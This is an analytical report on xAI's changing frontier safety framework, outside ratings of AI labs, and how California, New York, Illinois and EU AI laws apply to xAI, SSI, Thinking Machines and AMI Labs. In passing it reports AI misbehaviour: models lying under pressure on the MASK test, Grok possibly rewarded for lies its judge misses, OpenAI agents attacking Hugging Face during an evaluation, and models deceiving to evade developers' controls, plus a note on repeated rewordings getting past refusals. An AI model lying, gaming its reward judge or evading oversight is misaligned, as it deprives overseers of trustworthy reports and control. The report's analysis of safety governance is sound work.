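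At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including xAI, each agreed to publish a frontier safety framework, meaning its rules for testing and handling dangerous capabilities. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Thinking Machines and AMI Labs did not exist yet, but companies could join later, and four more companies had done so by December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by then, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not. xAI is on the list, but SSI and Thinking Machines are not.

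xAI began with a draft. In a copy dated 10 February 2025, xAI (2025) promised an updated version within three months. The draft applied only to "future models not currently in development". According to training dates that xAI disclosed later, work on both Grok 3 and Grok 4 had started around September 2024, so the draft apparently covered neither.

In a second copy, dated 20 February, xAI (2025) listed tests of dangerous knowledge with a limit of "X%" for each and an example of what X might be:

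| Test | Example limit for Grok | Score for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Practical virology | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists; 35.4% for the best models in January 2025 |
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
| Repairing lab protocols, multiple choice | 50% | 79% for human experts |
| Finding mistakes in lab protocols | 20% | 38.4% for the average expert |
| Hacking challenges | 30% | 35% for the leading model in 2024 |
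| Hazardous cybersecurity, multiple choice | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 |

These limits would have been strict, since in four of the six tests an existing model had already scored above the example limit. xAI wrote that its safeguards would be adequate only if Grok stayed within the limits. The draft also had placeholder limits for lying and for signs that a model valued power or resisted correction. But xAI had not committed to any of the numbers, and admitted that its plans for loss of control were "not yet fully developed".

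The three months ended in May 2025. xAI published the finished framework on 20 August, about three months late and six weeks after it released Grok 4.

### What the two thresholds allowed

The draft had eleven placeholder limits. In the finished framework, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for deploying a model:

- It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a private test that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
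- It must lie less than half the time on MASK, a public test of honesty.

The first condition limits what the model will answer, whereas the draft would have limited how well it scored on dangerous subjects. The difference matters if someone gets round the safeguards, because the model still has the knowledge. An average of 1 in 20 may also give little protection against a persistent user. If each rewording of a question had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 versions would have about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one. Real attempts are not independent, and xAI might block the user first, but the number of attempts a user gets matters as much as the average.

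The framework is still strongest on biology and chemistry. xAI worked with outside experts to identify the steps towards a weapon at which its filters should intervene, such as getting round supply controls or growing a pathogen in animal cells. For hacking, it relied on training the model to refuse. It justified this by saying that independent assessors, whom it didn't name, had found its models less capable than a human professional.

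MASK separates lying from being mistaken by first asking a model a question neutrally, to find out what it takes to be true, and then pressuring it to say something else. For example, a model might first say that a product is unsafe, then say it is safe when told to act as the manufacturer's spokesman.

A model that lied in 49 out of 100 such cases would have met xAI's condition. That would be a low standard for any lab, and especially awkward for xAI, because Musk's case for Grok's safety depends on honesty. xAI noted in the framework that making models larger may improve their accuracy without making them more honest.

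Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices at AI Lab Watch, objected more broadly in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong aims. He argued that the framework did very little to reduce risk. xAI's plans against misuse also disappointed him, but he considered them less important because they addressed only some of the ways people could misuse a model. Zvi agreed. xAI had not replied a week after the post first appeared.

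Stein-Perlman is mostly right about MASK. A model that never lies for a pretend manufacturer might still hide its own plans from its developers, which is the frightening case. But the test has some value, because a model that lies under mild pressure gives people little reason to trust what it says about itself.

One of xAI's safeguards against deception was an instruction in the system prompt not to mislead the user. A reader commenting on *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that businesses that buy the model can write their own system prompts. Those businesses could leave the instruction out.

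xAI also loosened some of the draft's wording. In February it had said that it would immediately notify the police of an imminent threat of serious harm. By August it said only that it "may" notify them if it decided this was warranted.

### How the numbers disappeared

On 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) replaced the document with a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", which it said complied with a new Californian law. It kept both numerical conditions and adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The August version had used the same damage threshold but required more than 100 deaths. xAI added that it would check for risks such as a model evading oversight before using the model widely inside the company.

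The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 is stronger in some ways (xAI, 2026). xAI now promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and to do a full assessment at least once a year. It plans its security against state-sponsored attackers, whereas under earlier versions it aimed only to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing its models. The new version also covers harmful manipulation alongside weapons, hacking and loss of control.

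But xAI has removed both numerical conditions without giving a reason, and it no longer names the public tests. It refers to thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins without saying what they are. Outsiders could use a model's MASK score to check whether it met the August condition, however lenient that condition was, but they can't check whether a risk is "acceptable" under criteria xAI doesn't publish.

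The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies, criticises xAI for giving no one defined decision-making authority and for having no advisory, audit or oversight body. Its reviewers therefore considered the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They used evidence collected up to 3 June, so they were judging the December version. The June version addresses part of the criticism by making evaluations a condition of public release, but it still doesn't specify who decides whether a model has passed.

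### Model cards and outside testers

xAI published its first model card at about the same time as the August framework. Grok 4 had then been public for roughly six weeks, during which users had found for themselves that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions. xAI has since published cards for later models, including Grok 4.1 in November 2025.

According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), another language model judges how bad Grok's behaviour is during training, and xAI lowers Grok's reward accordingly. xAI defines deception as knowingly making false statements meant to be believed, and measures it with a modified version of MASK. This is a serious attempt to train for honesty, but as with human raters, Grok can still be rewarded for lies the judge misses. Training on situations like those in MASK could also improve the score without making Grok more honest elsewhere.

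The value of having outsiders test a model before release depends on who pays them, whether they choose their own methods, how much access they get and whether they can publish what they find. Even the leading companies fall short on some of these points. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI gave some testers two to three weeks with GPT-5.5, including access to a version without its usual refusals. But testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish results from that period, and OpenAI had begun using the model widely inside the company before they finished.

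xAI named no outside testers in its card for Grok 4.1. Thinking Machines named four for Inkling and said what each of them looked for, although the public has only the company's summary of their findings. On this point, a company that started without much emphasis on safety has done clearly better than one whose founder calls AI a danger to civilisation.

xAI's best-known form of openness may also be fading. In its review of evidence up to June 2026, the institute found that xAI had last updated its public collection of Grok's system prompts in December 2025. It had also published no detailed description of how it wants Grok to behave, as OpenAI and Anthropic have for their models.

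### One chapter of the European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a set of voluntary measures that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives its publication date as 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is meant for the few companies that make the most advanced models.

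xAI said on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the safety chapter, as Reuters (2025) reported. It rejected the rest. In a statement that appears in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the company accepted that part of the code promotes AI safety but called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". Because it didn't sign the other two chapters, xAI has to show in some other way that it meets the EU's rules on transparency and copyright.

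Signing is some evidence in xAI's favour, since Meta declined to sign anything and xAI chose the chapter closest to Musk's stated fears. Signing also affected xAI's 2026 framework, which takes its four kinds of risk from that chapter.

In September 2026 the European Commission's list of signatories did not include SSI, Thinking Machines, AMI Labs or any of the five comparison labs, though the Commission warns that some new signatories may take time to appear. Its *General FAQ* states that companies can sign at any time, and that even those with no plans to build the most advanced models may sign the safety chapter. SSI's absence is not very informative, because it has no public model that the code could apply to. The absence of Thinking Machines is a little more informative, since it has had models on the market since July 2026.

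A signature doesn't prove much either. The French company Mistral signed both the whole code and the Seoul commitments, but it had not published a safety framework by June 2026 and came last in the Safety Index.

### Legal form and protection for staff

A company's legal form helps to determine whose interests its directors must consider. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI started in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit company. The next month it became a benefit corporation, a form similar to that of Thinking Machines, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". It quietly gave up that status in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. Yet as late as May 2025 it was still describing itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation, in a case against OpenAI that it had joined in November 2024. This may have been carelessness, but it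 is an embarrassing mistake for a company that promises truth above all, especially in a dispute over whether OpenAI had abandoned its own public purpose.

The change probably made little difference to how xAI treated safety. Benefit status requires a Nevada company to report each year on the good it does, but doesn't stop it from releasing a dangerous model. A stronger arrangement would let people who don't profit from some decisions make them. At Anthropic, for instance, a trust of five people with no financial stake in the company can choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. xAI, by contrast, now belongs to SpaceX, where Musk can elect the whole board. Thinking Machines has a public purpose, but Murati can reportedly outvote its other directors.

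A whistleblower policy sets out how employees can report wrongdoing and how the company will protect those who do. The institute compared nine companies' policies on 29 points and scored each out of 10. Anthropic scored 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. xAI had no public policy, so its score is based on a survey it completed for the previous edition. It did well for offering several ways to report a problem but got zero on AI safety, which covers matters such as deceiving regulators or breaking a published safety framework. A zero may simply mean that the institute found no information.

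xAI has since removed one of its few public promises on the subject. In both 2025 versions of its framework, it said that employees could anonymously report breaches of the framework and have protection from retaliation. The 2026 version lists "employee escalation" as a way to learn of incidents but no longer promises anonymity or protection. Employees may still have legal protection, but the company has stopped offering its own in public.

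A good whistleblower policy would matter most at SSI, because its employees are almost the only people who could tell whether safety was still ahead of capabilities. The public would probably learn of a problem only if one of them spoke up.

### How the Safety Index grades firms

The Future of Life Institute published its first Safety Index in November 2024 and further editions in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The latest edition works as follows:

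1. Staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, from public documents and a survey that they send to each company.
2. Seven outside experts grade the companies from A to F in the domains they know best. They judge against fixed standards, and decide for themselves how much weight each indicator deserves.
3. The institute converts the letters to numbers, where an A is 4 and an F is 0, and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain.
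4. It averages the six domains to get the overall score.

xAI fell from a D and fourth place in December 2025 to an F and seventh place out of nine in July 2026, when it scored 0.65. Its marks are shown here beside those of Anthropic, which had the highest score, 2.66.

| Domain, July 2026 | xAI | Anthropic | Weakness in xAI's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D- | C+ | No data on whether Grok can automate AI research |
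| Current harms | F | B- | Sexualised images, including of minors |
| Safety frameworks | D | B- | Nobody with defined authority to stop a release |
| Existential safety | F | D+ | Little sign of engagement with the subject |
| Governance and accountability | F | B | No public whistleblower policy; benefit status dropped |
| Information sharing | D | B+ | No published description of intended behaviour |

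The F makes xAI look further behind than it is. A score of 0.7 would have earned a D-, and Alibaba Cloud got that grade with 0.87. On existential safety, six of the nine companies got an F and none did better than a D+. Part of xAI's fall may come from the Index adding two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use. xAI also did not return the latest survey, so the reviewers had less information. But 35 of the 37 indicators were unchanged, and the image scandal, which contributed to the F for current harms, was a real failure.

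The reviewers also described xAI as largely silent on policy, apart from Musk's personal support for SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The Future of Life Institute listed no progress for xAI in its summary of the results and recommended that the company build a substantial safety team.

SSI, Thinking Machines and AMI have no grades because of how the Index selects companies. It mainly covers those that have deployed the most capable models, or once did and are still investing in new ones. The institute chose them using a public model ranking from 11 April 2026, with some allowance for regional balance. SSI and AMI had no model to rank, and Thinking Machines did not release Inkling until July. Their absence is therefore not evidence of how safe they are.

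The institute, which exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, is not neutral about AI. It published the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause. Its 37 indicators include whether a company has endorsed a call to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public supports it, and whether the company filled in the institute's survey. A lab that disagrees with the institute will lose marks on the ban indicator, but these two indicators can't explain a score of 0.65. Musk was an early financial supporter of the institute, so the F is harder to dismiss as the verdict of a group that was always hostile to him.

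### The letter and the accord

Some senior people at SSI signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, a 2026 statement on pacing AI progress. The letter does not commit SSI itself to anything. LeCun opposes a slowdown.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

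For xAI, the accord could matter more than its earlier signatures because the Safety Index criticised the company for having no audit or oversight body. An auditor who published their findings would be a bigger improvement than a committee of directors whom Musk can replace.

### What outsiders can check at each lab

The table also includes Reflection AI, from the comparison group, because it promised in 2025 to evaluate its models before release. "Partly" means that a lab has done some of what the row describes. "Nothing found" means only that no source cited here, up to December 2026, mentions the lab doing it.

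| Commitment | SSI | xAI | Thinking Machines | AMI Labs | Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No, August 2026 | Yes, August 2025; revised June 2026 | Partly, July 2026 | Nothing found | No, December 2025 |
| Model card | No, August 2026 (no model) | Yes, August 2025 | Yes, July 2026 | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Outside testing before release | No, August 2026 (no model) | Partly, August 2025 (unnamed testers) | Yes, July 2026 | Nothing found | Nothing found |
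| Signed at the Seoul summit | No, May 2024 (not yet founded) | Yes, May 2024 | No, May 2024 (not yet founded) | No, May 2024 (not yet founded) | Nothing found |
| EU code of practice | No, September 2026 | Partly, July 2025 | No, September 2026 | No, September 2026 | No, September 2026 |
| Legal form with a public purpose | Nothing found | No, since May 2024 | Yes, 2025 | Nothing found | Nothing found |
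| Public whistleblower policy | Nothing found | No, June 2026 | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Partly, 2026 (senior staff) | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| White House accord | No, September 2026 | Yes, September 2026 | No, September 2026 | No, September 2026 | No, September 2026 |

The number of yeses in the table is a poor guide to safety. xAI has the most, with four to Thinking Machines' three, despite what Grok did in 2025 and 2026. This is partly because xAI is older and larger, so it has had more chances to sign things and more people asking it to. The table also gives full credit for weak documents, so xAI's framework gets a "yes" even though it no longer has numbers in it.

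SSI releases nothing, so it can't publish a card for a public model or let outsiders test one before release. Two of its noes therefore follow from its plan. Keeping a dangerous model private may well be safer than releasing it with a careful model card.

But SSI could do several of these things without releasing a model. It could publish a framework that lists the conditions under which it would stop, set up a whistleblower policy, or let an outside group examine its models in confidence and confirm that it had done so. A framework matters before release too, because a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. SSI keeps its research secret, but it could publish a rule about when to stop without revealing how its models work.

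A lab may have safeguards it hasn't published. AMI might have a good whistleblower policy that it shows only to its staff, and SSI might test its models more thoroughly than anyone else. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that simply discloses little. But a lab that wants people to trust it on safety can easily settle the question by publishing what it already does, so the longer SSI stays silent, the less credit it should get for any safeguards it hasn't disclosed.

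## Which laws bind these labs

SSI can stay silent about its safeguards unless a law requires it to describe them. Three American states and the European Union now regulate the most powerful AI models, regardless of what the developers' founders promised. The duties depend on the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue and whether anyone outside the company can use the model. A young lab, or one that keeps its models in-house, can therefore avoid duties that apply to an older competitor.

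### California's SB 53

California acted first. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) reports that the governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026.

California's SB 53, archived in full as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10²⁶ operations, each roughly a single addition or multiplication. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its controlling owner.

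| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new model, giving its intended uses and restrictions | Every frontier developer |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Every frontier developer |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer |
| Let staff who manage such risks report dangers without retaliation | Every frontier developer |
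| Publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify material changes within 30 days | Large developers only |
| Summarise risk assessments, and outsiders' part in them, with each new model | Large developers only |
| Send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use | Large developers only |
| Give risk staff an anonymous way to report problems inside the company | Large developers only |

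Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law without risking that penalty, though an employee who suffered retaliation could still sue.

SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to get round its developer's controls in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, but not if this happens in a test the developer designed to provoke such behaviour. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was reported hurt and the agents were in a hacking evaluation, so lawyers could argue about whether the law required a report.

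SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks but lets them choose the thresholds, which rewards vagueness. When xAI dropped its numerical limits in June 2026, it left the attorney general with much less to enforce. The law also requires developers to publish a justification for a material change. xAI's new framework gives none, though the company may have published one elsewhere, and no authority appears to have accused it of a breach.

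### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions as California, including the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. If the company is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the Department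 of Financial Services can add reporting requirements.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the first of these state laws to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires disclosure statements from January 2027, and frameworks and annual audits from January 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

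An Illinois audit must assess whether senior staff have real authority to carry out the rules. This is relevant to xAI, which the Safety Index criticized for giving nobody defined decision-making authority. But the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, not whether the model is safe, so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

Illinois requires an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates for the employee, as California's SB 53 already does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mistakenly presents the channel as an advance on California. New York has no whistleblower provisions.

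Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that these laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, so a developer can't avoid them by having its headquarters elsewhere. The firm also reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations so far, though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

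### The EU AI Act

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, regardless of a company's revenue. As a rough test, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Companies that release such a model in the EU must document it for regulators and business customers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation but still need the copyright policy and the summary.

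Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has the capabilities that create such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The Commission can also designate models trained with less compute if their capabilities or impact are equivalent. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model should not qualify. If the argument fails, the developer must test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It also loses any open-source exemption.

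The European Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These probably include Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

### Models that stay inside the company

None of the three states treats internal use as deployment, so a developer that uses its model only internally does not have to publish a report on it. But a large developer's framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model might evade human oversight. The regular summaries to state officials are specifically about risks from internal use.

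The EU's position is less clear, because most duties under the AI Act begin when a company places a model on the market. The European Commission counts internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) says it is an open question whether the Act applies more widely to internal models, but argues that it should usually cover a model once the developer has built it into a system that staff in the EU use.

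The two main objections to Apollo's reading are that the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market or enters service, and that it exempts systems made and used solely for scientific research. Apollo replies that internal use can count as putting a system into service, and that research aimed at a product is not purely scientific. This seems reasonable, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

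| Law | When it applies | Trigger | Model used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | From January 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties also require over $500 million in revenue | Covered |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties also require over $500 million in revenue | Covered if developed or operated partly in New York |
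| Illinois SB 315 | In stages from January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties also require over $500 million in revenue | Covered, with framework duties from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | From August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Release of a general-purpose model; systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Disputed |

### Estimating the computing behind Inkling

Thinking Machines' first large model, Inkling, shows how hard it can be for an outsider to apply these thresholds. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is

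operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the small pieces of text, image or sound that a model learns from. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the model.

Inkling has 975 billion parameters, but Thinking Machines reports that only 41 billion are active for each token. Each of its expert layers sends a token to 6 of 256 specialised sub-networks, called experts, plus 2 that every token uses. Training takes about 6 operations per active parameter for each token, or 246 billion in total. On this estimate, Inkling would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 41 trillion tokens and California's threshold of 10²⁶ after about 407 trillion.

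Inkling's model card doesn't give the number of training tokens or the total compute used. Training on 30 trillion tokens would have taken about 7.4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly three-quarters of the EU threshold. Training on 50 trillion would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

The formula covers only the main training run. It leaves out the reinforcement learning and fine-tuning that follow, which SB 53 expressly includes, as well as the extra computing used to relate distant parts of a long document and to generate synthetic training data. The true figure is therefore probably higher than the estimate, perhaps by enough to cross the EU's threshold. It is much less likely to cross California's. If Inkling trained on 30 trillion tokens, that would require the omitted computing to be more than 12 times that of the main run.

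The calculation also shows a weakness of thresholds based on training compute. If all 975 billion parameters were active for every token, Inkling would reach 10²⁵ after only 1.7 trillion tokens. Efficient designs let a lab build a more capable model without crossing the threshold, which is a good reason for the Commission's power to designate models below it.

### Where each lab stands

xAI is the only one of the four that has publicly acknowledged a duty under these laws. Its December 2025 framework claimed to comply with California's, which suggests that at least one of its models exceeds 10²⁶ operations. Revenue is no obstacle, because xAI belongs to SpaceX, which earns far more than $500 million from rockets and satellite internet. The affiliate rule probably covered xAI even before the merger, since Musk controlled both companies. SB 53 therefore almost certainly requires xAI to give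 its risk staff an anonymous reporting channel, even though the company has dropped that promise from its framework.

Any model above California's threshold is also above the EU's. xAI signed the chapter of the EU code meant for the most advanced models. The European investigation of Grok's images falls under a separate law, the Digital Services Act.

Thinking Machines is probably outside the state laws for now. Inkling seems to fall below 10²⁶ operations, and the company had been selling Tinker for only three months by the end of 2025, so it is very unlikely to have earned $500 million that year. The EU's basic rules almost certainly apply, because Inkling generates text, anyone can download it, and its training would have passed 10²³ operations after about 407 billion tokens.

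Inkling's open licence may exempt Thinking Machines from giving regulators its technical documentation, which would include the amount of computing used. But the exemption applies only if Inkling doesn't pose systemic risk, and the amount of computing is the main evidence for that. The public has to trust the company to notify the Commission if Inkling crossed the threshold for systemic risk. Even if exempt, the company must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. It is doubtful that it has done so, because the card describes the sources in two sentences and Willison found the separate data document almost empty.

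SSI works partly in Palo Alto, so California can regulate it even if it never releases anything. It counts as a frontier developer only if it has begun a training run that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations, and nobody outside the company knows whether it has. Nvidia's hardware should make such a run easier. If SSI has begun one, it must report critical incidents, protect its risk staff and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban on misleading statements could then apply to its claim that safety "always remains ahead", though the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

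But SSI is almost certainly not a large developer. The $8 billion it has reportedly raised from investors is not revenue, and the investors' own revenue counts only if one of them controls SSI. California's law therefore does not require SSI to provide a safety framework or summaries of internal risk. New York's law would apply to SSI only if it developed or ran a model partly in that state. The EU's rules probably don't apply either, unless SSI uses a model in the EU.

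AMI Labs is based in Paris, so it is much more closely connected to EU law, but its models may not fit the definitions. A JEPA predicts summaries of future situations and doesn't need to generate text, images or video, so it could fail the Commission's rough test however much computing it used. The test isn't absolute, so the Commission could still treat a sufficiently general world model as general-purpose. AMI has no product, and there is no public evidence that it has trained a model using anywhere near 10²⁵ operations.

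| Lab | State laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Known: it published a framework for California. Inferred: it is a large developer under all three laws | Known: it signed the code's safety chapter. Inferred: its models exceed 10²⁵ operations |
| Thinking Machines | Inferred: below the thresholds | Inferred: the basic rules apply. Unknown: whether Inkling exceeds 10²⁵ operations |
| SSI | Inferred: not a large developer. Unknown: whether it is a frontier developer | Inferred: outside the rules until it releases or uses a model in the EU |
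| AMI Labs | Inferred: below the thresholds | Inferred: outside the general-purpose rules for now |

Apart from xAI's framework, no public filing or enforcement step under these four laws appears to name any of the four labs. This is only weak evidence that nothing has happened, because California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from public records requests. California's first annual report on incidents, due from January 2027, will be anonymized. New York's list of companies that have filed disclosure statements should be more useful, since it will show which developers accept that they count as large under the law.

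The revenue test especially favors SSI, which plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence. SSI would not become a large developer until the year after it earned more than $500 million, by which time the superintelligence would already be in use. California law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions so that "large" covers "well-resourced frontier developers". SSI is plainly well-resourced, but the definition will continue to exclude it unless the legislature changes the law.
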